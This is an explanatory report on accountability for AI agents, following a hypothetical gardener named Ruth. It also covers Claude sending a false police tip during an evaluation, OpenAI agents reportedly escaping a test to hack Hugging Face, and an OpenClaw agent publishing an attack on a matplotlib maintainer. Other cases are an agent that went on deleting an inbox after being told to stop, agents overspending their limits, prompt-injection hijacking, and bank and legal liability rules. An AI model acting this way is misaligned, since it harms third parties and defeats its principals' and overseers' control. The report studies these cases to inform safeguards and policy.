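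Anthropic could later compare the tip with Claude's instructions. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out sending forms. Without the instructions, the tip would look like plain disobedience rather than at least partly the result of a gap in the rules.

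Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. The police say the company told them on 7 October, but ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) gives the date as 8 October, after Anthropic had finished its technical checks. The police called the delay unacceptable. The tip did no known damage, since the site marked it as spam and investigators never received it.

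The police had held the false tip since July. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that they found it in the website's records once they knew to look. But Claude had left the name and contact fields blank, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, so the police could not trace the sender from the form. Anthropic's transcript showed who had written the tip and under what instructions.

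Anthropic made the discovery during a large review of transcripts, which it began in July after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. Such a search can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained access to outsiders' systems. The scan found three incidents but missed a set of relevant transcripts that included a fourth, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first filter picked out 9.2 million, which Claude itself reviewed, and the search found no other cases as serious as the four.

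Anthropic sorted the tip and the other cases into four categories in its October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), and judged that their real-world impact was minimal. It also stopped the test that produced the tip and cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards worked.

This case shows that an action can go unnoticed for ten weeks even when the company responsible has a transcript, software to search it and staff to do the searching. It doesn't show how often assistants send false messages, because the model was making up tasks on random pages, which no customer is likely to ask for. Ruth has fewer records than Anthropic, and her assistant's mistakes may be as easy to miss as a tip in a spam folder. But she also has far less to search, and she knows from Mrs Keller's phone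 call which day to start with.

### Reconstructing one bad week

On Saturday morning, Ruth sits down with her sent mail, her card statement, the login histories of her accounts, and the chat in which she gave the assistant its tasks.

The sent folder shows that the $4,200 quote went out at 10:42 on Tuesday, when Ruth was measuring a garden without her laptop. In the chat, she had asked the assistant to "answer the Keller enquiry", and it had replied that it had done so. She finds an old price list in her files that would produce the lower figure, which makes a misreading likely. But the assistant could also have offered a discount because of a message in her inbox. She also can't remember what she tapped on her phone that morning.

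The card statement shows a $70 charge from the railway on Wednesday. Ruth had allowed one ticket for up to $60. The confirmation email lists $58 for the ticket and $12 for travel insurance. This is the clearest case of the week, because she has her limit in writing and two records from outside companies. But neither record shows whether the assistant chose the insurance or overlooked a box that the website had already ticked.

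Thursday's login to the bookkeeping service doesn't prove that the assistant used it, since she might have logged in herself over lunch. The service doesn't list the pages anyone viewed, so if the assistant did log in, it may have read one invoice or all of them.

On Friday, a man phones to ask why nobody has answered his enquiry about a pond. Ruth finds his email in the trash. Gmail doesn't show who put it there, and she sometimes deletes real enquiries by mistake along with the advertising.

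| Event | Request | Authority | Action | Data touched | Result | Safe from changes by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keller quote | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Train ticket and insurance | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, on the card statement |
| Bookkeeping login | No | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Enquiry in the trash | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |

The authority and data columns are the emptiest. Ruth can find what the assistant sent, bought or moved, because those actions changed something. Reading leaves no trace that she can see, so she can't learn which clients' messages it opened that week or which details it passed to another tool. The provider might be able to tell her if it logged the calls and kept the logs, which might also settle the question of Tuesday's approval.

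A good log could show that the model had opened the old price list a minute before it chose $4,200. No log would fully explain the choice, but that record would be enough for most purposes, certainly including Mrs Keller's.

The last column should affect how much weight Ruth gives each source. The assistant can't edit a card statement, but its mailbox permission may let it trash or permanently delete the messages it sent. If it had permanently deleted the pond enquiry, her mailbox would look as if the man had never written. She would then depend on his phone call or on another copy, such as one her website's contact form might keep. Some clients hire another gardener without phoning, and Ruth's accounts won't show that she lost them.

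### Whether anyone has to report it

Laws that require AI companies to report incidents mostly cover much more serious events. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office. These involve deaths, injuries or catastrophic risk, and the law sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. The EU's AI Act includes a duty to report serious harm to people, property or fundamental rights involving high-risk systems. An ordinary email assistant is usually not a high-risk system, and a $600 discount on a garden design would not count as serious harm under the Act.

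A newer American requirement comes closer. On the day Anthropic published its October report, Trump administration officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties of security incidents involving their models, as Ghaffary reports. A spokesman for the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, called disclosure "not optional", according to The Indian Express. That might help the next police department affected by such an incident. It probably wouldn't help Ruth, because her assistant used access she had given it, and her provider may see only normal use in the week's events and so not notice the mistake it would need to tell her about.

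Data protection law could place duties on Ruth. If she worked in the EU and her assistant had sent one client's alarm code to another, that would probably count as a personal data breach. Because her business decides how to use its clients' data, Ruth would have to report the breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless it was unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to the client was high, she would have to tell the client too. She would also have to describe what had happened, using whatever records she had.

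## Tracing an agent back to the person behind it

When Mrs Keller got a quote she didn't understand, she could phone Ruth. Other third parties may have only an account with an invented name. They can see what the account did but not who set it up.

Attribution means linking an action to the agent that took it, and the agent to the person behind it. Either link can be missing. In February 2026, a programmer knew that an agent had attacked him in public, but he didn't know whose agent it was. Amazon, by contrast, knows which customer is logged in, but can't always tell whether she or her software is shopping.

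### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, and review changes that outsiders propose on GitHub, a website for sharing code. That February, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement in response to a task labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). The agent using the account called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, the software that had emptied much of Summer Yue's inbox. Shambaugh closed the proposal on 10 February because the task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*.

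The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh by name. The post accused him of "gatekeeping" and claimed he had decided "that AI agents aren't welcome contributors", as quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) dates the post to 11 February and notes that Shambaugh disputed some of its claims. The agent later published an apology but left the post online.

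Shambaugh investigated the agent and described his findings in a series of blog posts, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). With help from a reader, he extracted the account's activity from GitHub. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours into that period.

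The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its account soon became inactive. He also asked GitHub not to delete the account, so that a public record would survive.

### How far the agent acted alone

The 59 hours of activity are good evidence that software was running the account, since nobody works through three nights at regular intervals. Shambaugh adds that the agent researched and wrote posts of about 1,000 words back to back, faster than a person could. The posts contained obvious factual errors and had the bold type and short lead-in questions typical of AI writing, while the operator's own statement wandered and had spelling mistakes.

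None of this shows whether anyone ordered the attack. The activity on GitHub would look the same whether the operator asked for an attack or typed "write something about this man" and left the agent unattended. Only the operator's messages to the agent could settle the question, and nobody outside has seen a full log of them.

The operator denies having ordered the attack or read it before publication. The operator says the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and describes supervising it with replies of five to ten words, such as "respond how you want". When the agent reported that people had reacted badly, the operator told it to "act more professional". The written denial includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is presumably missing a "not".

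The operator also published the agent's "soul document", a text file that describes the personality an OpenClaw agent should adopt. This one described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to "stand down" if it was right. It contained no order to harm anyone and none of the tricks people use to get past a model's safety training. OpenClaw agents can edit this file, and the operator claimed not to know when the line about standing down had appeared. A copy on the agent's blog supports the published version, matching it except for the last few lines, which are missing. But the operator could also post to that blog, so the copies aren't independent.

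| Question | What the public record shows | What the operator says |
|---|---|---|
| Did software run the account? | Almost certainly | Yes, an OpenClaw agent |
| Did anyone order the attack? | Nothing either way | No |
| Did anyone read it before publication? | Nothing either way | No |
| Which model wrote it? | Unknown | The agent used several models |
| Who is the operator? | Somebody who could post to the agent's blog | No name given |

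Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval. He gives a 20% chance that an operator directed or approved it and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an AI, according to the AI Incident Database. Shambaugh was the target of the attack, but he sets out the evidence against his own view. The operator waited six days, stayed anonymous and could have sent the agent messages at any point. Somebody created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story taking off, which suggests a possible profit motive, though he thinks unconnected opportunists were more likely behind it.

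404 Media is warier of claims about independent agents because people had posed as bots on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Shambaugh cites an early estimate that humans produced 54% of the activity there. That is a reason for suspicion about agents in general, but it doesn't explain 59 hours of steady work on GitHub. His estimate of a 5% chance that a human was posing as the agent seems about right. The split between the other two possibilities depends heavily on whether one believes the operator.

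### Why no company had the full picture

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between models from several providers. If that is true, each company had only part of the evidence. GitHub could see the account's proposals and comments but not the operator's instructions. A model provider would have received the agent's requests only while its own model was in use. One provider might have processed the rejected code and another the blog post, and neither would have had an obvious reason to connect them. The soul document and the operator's messages were on the virtual machine.

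Some of these companies may have known who was paying. But Shambaugh would have had to find out which companies to ask, then persuade each to search its records and match the results. ComplexDiscovery's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Amazon Injunction* points out that records of commercial shopping agents can be similarly scattered.

Running OpenClaw on a separate machine with separate accounts is a sensible precaution, but it also removes most of the traces that would lead back to the owner. The operator may therefore not have been trying to hide.

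Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh proposed a test for anyone who claimed to run the agent. The claimant would send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove control of the account without revealing a name, but the proof would be weaker than usual because the agent could also post from those accounts.

In covering Shambaugh's case, the technology site Ars Technica published quotes from him that its reporter's AI tool had made up. The site retracted the article, the reporter apologised, and more than 1,300 commenters knew whom to be angry with, whereas Shambaugh had not known who was behind the agent. He argues that reputation keeps people honest only when others can tell who did what, and he wants rules that make agents identifiable and their operators traceable. The operator has kept their privacy, while the Casualty Actuarial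 Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* reports that Shambaugh lost a great deal of his by telling the story in public to defend himself.

### Identifiers, signatures, tokens and registries

Most websites still rely on the user-agent string, a short label that a browser or other program sends with each request. It is only text, so any program can send any label. Six of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index sent an ordinary Chrome browser's label, and at most nine had a documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Even an accurate label usually names only the product, which many thousands of people may use.

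Suppose Ruth wants 40 lavender plants, but her AI assistant orders 400 from a nursery. The nursery has already dug them up and wants to know who is responsible. Four proposed tools would each provide part of the answer.

The most basic method is to give each agent instance, meaning each separately running copy, its own identifier. Ruth's copy might be A-417, and somebody else's copy of the same product A-418. The identifier's issuer checks who Ruth is and keeps a private record that she is responsible for A-417. The nursery sees only the number, but it can cite that number in a complaint about the agent, and the issuer can pass the complaint on to Ruth.

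An identifier alone is no safer than a user-agent string, because another agent could also call itself A-417. Signed requests are meant to prevent this. The agent holds a private key, a secret number, and its provider publishes a matching public key. The agent uses the private key to compute a signature for each request, and the nursery's website uses the public key to check it:

signature = sign(private key, request and time)

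valid or not = verify(public key, request and time, signature)

Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key. If an agent signs an order to a nursery for 40 plants and someone changes it to 400 on the way, the signature check fails. Including the time in the signed order stops an eavesdropper from copying it and sending it again next week. The internet standard HTTP Message Signatures already describes how to sign web requests. A provider could use a separate key for each instance of its agent, or one key for its whole product, in which case the nursery would learn only which company's agent had called.

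A valid signature doesn't show that Ruth authorised anything. To show that, the agent needs a delegation token, which identifies both the user and the agent acting for her. Ruth's could allow A-417 to buy plants for her business, up to $300, until Friday. The nursery's system would then refuse an order for 400 plants that cost more than $300. It could also record that A-417 had acted for Ruth. Most services can't do this because their logs record only the user. OAuth, the standard behind Ruth's mailbox token, has an extension that can carry both names, but every service along the way has to read and store them.

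The last piece is a registry where the nursery can look up A-417. The public entry might give the provider, an address for complaints and whether the issuer has cancelled the identifier, while Ruth's name stays in a private record. A single public body could run the registry, or private companies could run their own and recognise one another's numbers. Domain name registration offers a precedent. Anyone could once look up the name and address of a website's owner, but since the GDPR took effect in 2018, registrars have hidden most of these details and disclosed them only on request.

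These tools exist in parts, and official work on joining them up is at an early stage. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's standards agency, published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), written for a NIST centre that helps businesses with cybersecurity. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a talk on the feedback and NIST's next steps, scheduled for 10 November. NIST says that agents able to act autonomously need strong standards for identity and authorisation, but a concept paper doesn't oblige anyone to use them. Designs made for businesses would also help most where an employer already knows whose agents it is running, and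 Shambaugh had no such relationship with MJ Rathbun's operator.

### Whether a shopping agent has to declare itself

Even good tools don't help if agents don't use them, and providers have a strong reason not to, because a website that recognises an agent can refuse it. In September 2026, Amazon's robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which pages they may fetch, barred 99 named agents from the entire site, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026). Google's shopping agent was on the list, but Meta's Muse was not, because Meta had published no label for it. Meta had instead told users that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity".

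The main court case on this question concerns the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) reports that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to interact with the store, and that Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. In an October letter, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity "stop disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser". Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

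In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from customers' Amazon accounts, finding that Amazon's permission was necessary even if the customer had given hers (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban. It reasoned that the hacking law applies to persons and that the assistant "is a tool, not a person", so the customer had accessed Amazon herself, through her own computer. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) stresses that the ruling is narrow. The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, and a footnote preserves Amazon's right to regulate access through its terms of service for users.

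On 10 September, the appeals court refused to rehear the case (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December, a district judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). Amazon still has to prove those claims, so there is no final judgment on whether a shopping agent must declare itself.

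For now, the duty comes from Amazon's terms, which require agents to identify themselves and restrict them to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* interprets Amazon's 2025 letter as allowing Perplexity to continue if its agents identified themselves. But an agent restricted to public pages can't check an order or buy anything from a customer's account, so Perplexity would have lost much of its product by identifying its agents.

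The terms also bind the wrong party, because Ruth accepted them when she opened her Amazon account, but Perplexity or Meta decides what label her agent sends. She could break the rule without knowing it existed, and she may have no setting to change the label. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now pursue customers instead. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports a software industry association's complaint that the August ruling "creates profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for its acts.

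Amazon has commercial as well as security reasons to keep agents out. It earned more than $68 billion from advertising in 2025, and agents don't look at sponsored products the way shoppers do. But its request for disclosure is consistent with its own practice. The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* (2026) reports that Amazon's own agent, Buy for Me, identifies itself to other shops and lets brands opt out. Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, has agreed to let Muse complete purchases. A rule that agents must declare themselves would be easier to defend if it also limited the grounds on which a dominant shop may refuse them. Without such limits, the rule mainly lets the shop veto its customers' choice of software.

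### Agents that don't cooperate

OpenClaw is open source, so anyone can download and change it. If its developers built in an identifier, an operator could delete the few lines of code that send it. If the operator also ran an openly available model on a home computer, nobody could trace them through a model provider.

Operators would find it harder to avoid the platforms where their agents act. GitHub, for example, could require every account run by software to provide a registered identifier. The operator of MJ Rathbun, who described the agent as an experiment in contributing to scientific projects, might well have registered it to gain access. Someone planning an attack would more likely have the agent claim to be human. GitHub would then have to ask everyone else to prove they are human, which would burden people who had never used an agent.

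Identifiers would work best for large commercial products and users with nothing to hide, so registration is weak protection against deliberate harassment. Identifiers would still be useful, because a mistaken order for lavender is more common than a malicious blog post, and a nursery that can reach the right person the same day may need nothing more.

Stolen identities create a different problem, because a signature proves only that the signer has the key. If malware copies the key from Ruth's laptop, a thief's agent can sign as A-417, and every check will lead to her. She would be worse off than under today's vague logs, because a valid signature looks like proof. Keys that expire within hours and a quick way to cancel an identifier both reduce the danger. A thief could also register an agent with somebody else's documents, and the private records behind a registry would attract criminals.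 Prompt injection can cause harm without any theft, because the real agent signs an order that a stranger planted.

Ruth therefore needs a way to contest an attribution. If the nursery holds the signed order and her provider holds a log of what the agent read beforehand, those records could together show that the order began with a stranger's email. An identifier without a record of the agent's actions would link the order to Ruth but give her little evidence to dispute her responsibility for it.

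### What anonymity protects

Many people have good reasons to keep their names from the websites their agents visit. A tenant might compare her landlord's advertisements with the city's list of rent-controlled flats. An employee might look up how to report a safety violation, or a woman might search for a refuge from her husband. They could all do this without giving a name if they browsed for themselves, and they shouldn't lose that option because they use an agent.

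Journalists and researchers use automated tools to study companies that would rather not be studied. Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) summarises a brief in which the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union warned that Amazon's interpretation of the hacking laws would discourage such work. The brief concerned those laws, not registries, but requiring researchers to give every company their names could have a similar effect.

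Replacing a person's name with a number only partly protects their privacy. If agent A-417 visits a clinic, a bookshop and a political forum, the three can combine their records into a profile, and a single purchase with a delivery address identifies the person. Issuing a different number for each site would prevent this, but the sites could then not tell that one agent was harassing people on all of them unless the issuer, which can see every number, looked into complaints. An agent probably shouldn't need a personal identifier to read public pages. A private link to a responsible person is easier to justify when the agent posts about a named person or makes a purchase, because those actions affect somebody else more directly.

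### Who should be able to unmask a user, and on what evidence

Most third parties don't need to know who is behind an agent to get relief. The nursery wants the order cancelled, and Shambaugh asked the operator to turn the agent off. Anyone who can identify a harmful action and the identifier attached to it should be able to message the user through the identifier's issuer and have the records preserved. This should happen quickly because some agent transcripts are kept for only 30 days. Temporarily pausing the agent should require somewhat more, such as evidence that the harm is continuing, since a business could otherwise use false complaints to disable its rivals' agents.

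Disclosing a name is hard to reverse, and a court should normally make the decision. A provider might protect a paying customer, or give in to a large retailer whose cooperation it needs. The injured person isn't neutral either. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and demographic but kept them to himself because he didn't want a witch hunt. Others might publish such clues and identify the wrong person.

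American courts already have a workable test for deciding when to identify an anonymous speaker. In *Dendrite v. Doe*, a 2001 New Jersey case, a company sought the name of someone who had criticised it on a message board. The court required a plaintiff to try to notify the speaker, quote the exact statements it is suing over and produce evidence for each part of its claim. A judge then weighs the strength of the case and the need for the name against the right to speak anonymously. The company failed because it hadn't shown that the posts harmed it.

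Shambaugh might also fail this test. He would have to separate false statements of fact from opinions, and "gatekeeping" is probably an opinion. Even if he showed that an agent had written about him at length and hurtfully, he might not be entitled to the operator's name. This is a drawback of the test, but a lower standard would also let a company expose any customer whose agent posted a bad review.

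For agents, the test should also require the applicant to show why the records point to this user, and let the user reply that somebody stole the key or planted the instruction. When there is a credible threat to someone's life, the police can't wait for that exchange, so a provider should be able to disclose the name immediately and have a judge review the decision afterwards. Amazon's complaint about undeclared agents wouldn't meet either standard, but Amazon doesn't need it to because it already has its customers' names.

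## Who pays when an agent causes a loss

Ruth's bank doesn't need a registry to find out whose agent moved money, because the account is in her name. The dispute is about who bears the loss. In October and November 2026, several large American banks changed their terms to make customers responsible for what outside agents do in their accounts, or warned customers that they would be responsible. Federal law limits such terms, but it protects Ruth much less against losses caused by her own agent than against theft.

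### What the banks' terms say

Citi (2026) added a section on outside AI agents to its online agreement in November, cautioning customers against using them. If Ruth gives an agent her login anyway, the bank will treat everything the agent does as authorised by her, even if it misunderstood her or went beyond what she allowed. The bank also accepts no duty to investigate an action that conflicts with her instructions. Under these terms, a chat showing that she set a $60 limit wouldn't help her.

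Under the harshest clause, if the login she gave the agent reaches other people or other agents, Citi will consider their actions authorised too. As written, this would cover a thief who copied her password from the provider's server and emptied her account.

Wells Fargo's summary of its new terms, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), tells customers that requests through an AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The new section itself, in force since 24 November, goes further. According to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*, it states that customers use agents at their own risk, treats all the agents' transactions as authorised and disclaims any duty to monitor them.

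*Bankerna*, an article on the Swedish business site Realtid, describes an unusual extra condition at Wells Fargo. A customer who ends an agent's authority must do so in time, keep proof and show it if the bank asks. She stays liable until the bank hears of the cancellation. A spokesperson explained that customers can grant and cancel an agent's access outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't always see it. That is a fair reason to want notice. But Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove that she ordered the agent to stop and it carried on, as Summer Yue's agent did in her mailbox.

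Wells Fargo already had a similar rule for human helpers. The May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) makes a customer responsible for transactions by a person she has appointed, including ones she "did not want or intend". That person gets his own username and password, and the bank offers tools to limit what he can do, whereas an agent that uses Ruth's login can do anything she can do in her account.

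JPMorgan Chase forbids outsiders to log in with a customer's credentials. A customer who lets an AI agent do so anyway is liable for all the losses, even if the agent does something she never intended. Realtid dates these terms to 27 October, while National Law Review says the updated agreement takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bank's website *Terms of Use* also treat the use of AI agents designed to get round its restrictions as unauthorised access. Chase can therefore treat an agent's access as unauthorised and still regard the agent as the customer's representative when a payment goes wrong. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, since someone who breaks a rule by lending out a key can still be responsible for what goes missing.

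PNC's new agreement bars outside agents from transactions unless the bank specifically permits them, according to EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts*. WPXI's *PNC moves to bar third-party AI agents from transacting on customer accounts* (2026) reports that the agreement takes effect on 19 December.

| Bank | Outside agents in the account | Agent's mistakes | A leak or hack |
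|---|---|---|---|
| Citi | Not permitted to log in | Customer pays | Customer pays, even for leaked credentials |
| Wells Fargo | Allowed, but the bank may block them | Customer pays | Use is at the customer's own risk |
| JPMorgan Chase | Not permitted to log in | Customer pays | Customer takes on all risks |
| PNC | No payments without the bank's consent | Customer pays | Customer pays |
| Bank of America | Warning not to share credentials | Customer may have to pay | Customer may have to pay |

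PNC's entries in the last two columns are based on TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, which describes PNC's terms as mirroring Citi's. Bank of America's entries are based on a general warning that customers may be responsible for whatever results from sharing their credentials.

### Security, and cheap deposits

The banks' main argument is about security. As National Law Review points out, they can't tell an agent that has Ruth's password from Ruth herself. Charles Schwab's chief executive said that 10 to 20 times a week, his firm blocks unauthorised agents trying to move clients' money. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account. Before it opens accounts to agents, it also wants to settle who is liable for payments that an AI authorises, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026).

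The banks would also lose money if agents managed their customers' cash well. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them about $47 billion a year, nearly half their combined annual earnings. The average American checking account pays 0.1%. If Ruth keeps $10,000 in one, she earns $10 a year. An assistant that moved the money to an account paying 3.3% would earn her $330.

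According to Realtid, Luca Cian, a professor at the University of Virginia, told Wired that banks are blocking outside agents while building their own. Citi's new section exempts the bank's own AI tools, and TechRadar reports that customers face no extra liability for using them. The investor David Sacks thinks banks should support agents that customers direct. In The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026), he points to American Express, which has an authorised connection to Muse that lets users limit and revoke access. But he would still be cautious about full access through a customer's own login.

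Both motives are probably real. The security argument is strong against an agent that has Ruth's password, but much weaker against one with its own credential and a spending limit that the bank enforces. If banks refuse to offer that kind of connection once it is practical, the wish to keep deposits will look like the better explanation for the refusal. For now, most banks still allow read-only connections.

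### What federal law calls unauthorised

Whatever the agreement says, American banks have to follow Regulation E. It implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, which gave people enough confidence to move from cheques to cards. It covers transfers and debit card payments from personal accounts. A transfer is unauthorised, in the definition that Bankers Compliance's *Electronic Fund Transfers* quotes, if it meets three conditions:

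1. A person other than the consumer initiated it.
2. That person had no actual authority to do so.
3. The consumer received no benefit from it.

Even then, the definition excludes a transfer by someone the consumer gave the "access device" to, meaning the card, code or other means of getting into the account. The exclusion ends once she has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers.

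*Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* (2016), an official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, gives a relative or co-worker as an example of someone a consumer might authorise to make payments. If Ruth lends her brother her debit card to buy $50 of groceries and he also buys a $2,000 television, she is fully liable. But if a stranger tricks her into handing over the card, his payments are unauthorised. The interpretation doesn't mention software.

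Under eCFR's *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, the current text of the rule, Ruth can notify the bank in person, by phone or in writing, and a letter counts from the moment she posts it. But disconnecting the account in her assistant's settings doesn't notify the bank. If the assistant still has a working login, she may still be liable for a later payment.

For transfers that do count as unauthorised, the rule limits what she can lose. If she reports a lost or stolen access device within two business days of learning about it, she owes at most $50. If she reports later, the limit is:

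most she can owe = the smaller of $500 and (A + B)

Here A is what the thief took before the two days ran out, up to $50. B is what he took after that and before she notified the bank, if the bank can show that quicker notice would have prevented it. She also has 60 days after the bank sends a statement to report any unauthorised transfer it shows. If she misses that deadline, there is no limit on what she can owe for later transfers that a report would have prevented.

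| A thief has Ruth's password | She tells the bank on | Most she can owe |
|---|---|---|
| He takes $2,000 on Tuesday, and she finds out on Wednesday | Friday | $50 |
| She finds out on Monday, and he takes $2,000 on Thursday | Friday | $500 |
| She overlooks a small theft on a statement sent on 30 January, and he takes $2,000 on 15 April | 16 April | $2,000, plus a limited share of the first theft |

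The bank can't raise these limits by contract. It also can't raise them because the customer was careless, even if she wrote her PIN on the card, according to *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* in the Federal Reserve's Consumer Compliance Outlook. The bank also has to prove that a transfer was authorised. Under Citi's agreement, the bank's own records are "conclusive" unless there is substantial evidence against them, but a contract can't take away rights that the Act gives consumers.

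### Three losses of $2,000

Suppose that Ruth has given the assistant the login to her personal account, and that her bank hasn't blocked it.

**The agent misreads her instruction.** She writes, "Pay Martin the $2,000 for the kitchen." Her list of payees includes two Martins, a kitchen fitter and a former lodger, and the agent pays the lodger.

As far as the bank is concerned, Ruth bears the loss whether or not software can be an agent in the legal sense, which lawyers dispute. If the assistant is only a tool, Ruth initiated the transfer herself, so the transfer fails the first condition. If the law treats the assistant or its provider as a separate person, Ruth gave that person access, so the exclusion applies. The Ninth Circuit viewed Perplexity's assistant as a mere tool in a case about hacking law, but the same reasoning would hurt customers in a dispute with their bank.

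Ruth has a claim against the lodger, because someone who receives money by mistake normally has to return it. Whether she gets it back depends on whether he is honest and still has the money.

**The agent exceeds her instruction.** She allows a deposit of up to $500 on a sofa, and the assistant pays the full price of $2,000. This case closely resembles the one of the brother with the debit card. If she hasn't told the bank that the assistant no longer has access, she is probably liable for the full $2,000. The bank could also argue that she benefited, because she gets the sofa.

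Ruth's argument would be slightly stronger if she had given the assistant her login only to check her balance. The CFPB's comment describes a consumer who hands over access and also "grants authority to make transfers", and she would not have granted that authority. But the exclusion itself requires only that the consumer hand over access, so this argument might well fail.

**A stranger hijacks the agent.** Ruth receives an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant sends $2,000 to the person who wrote it. She can argue that the stranger initiated the transfer and that she never gave him access to anything. The bank can reply that the assistant initiated it with a login she supplied. The comment on fraud doesn't settle this, because it covers a thief who obtains the access device from the consumer, and this stranger only influenced software that had her password, without ever having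 it himself.

If the transfer was unauthorised, Ruth would owe $50 at most, and perhaps nothing, because nobody lost or stole the login. If it was authorised, she would owe all $2,000. A bank that had already spotted suspicious transfers might be in a weaker position, because the rule can count what a bank knows as notice even if the customer hasn't called.

Ruth's case is much stronger if the provider leaks her password and a thief uses it to log in. The thief is a person other than the consumer, he has no authority, and she gave the password to the provider, not to him. In this case, Citi's clause on leaked credentials conflicts most clearly with Regulation E. A bank that relied on the clause to refuse a refund would probably be asking her to waive protection that the law doesn't let her waive.

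Specialists disagree about how settled the law is. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a legal briefing, considers disputes between users and their banks "largely settled" against the user. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), written for the banks' lobby, finds it unclear at best whether the exclusion applies to AI agents. Banks would gain if it clearly did, so their doubt deserves some weight. The briefing is probably right about agents that misread or exceed their instructions, but too confident about agents that are hijacked. Albu reports that regulators think the law may need clarifying, and Hill's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* (2026) quotes lawyers who expect litigation.

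### Why it matters how she pays

Credit cards fall under a different rule, Regulation Z, which limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. A payment doesn't count as unauthorised if the person who made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's behaviour leads others to reasonably believe that someone may act for her. If Ruth saves her card in the assistant, it probably has apparent authority even when it breaks her spending limit.

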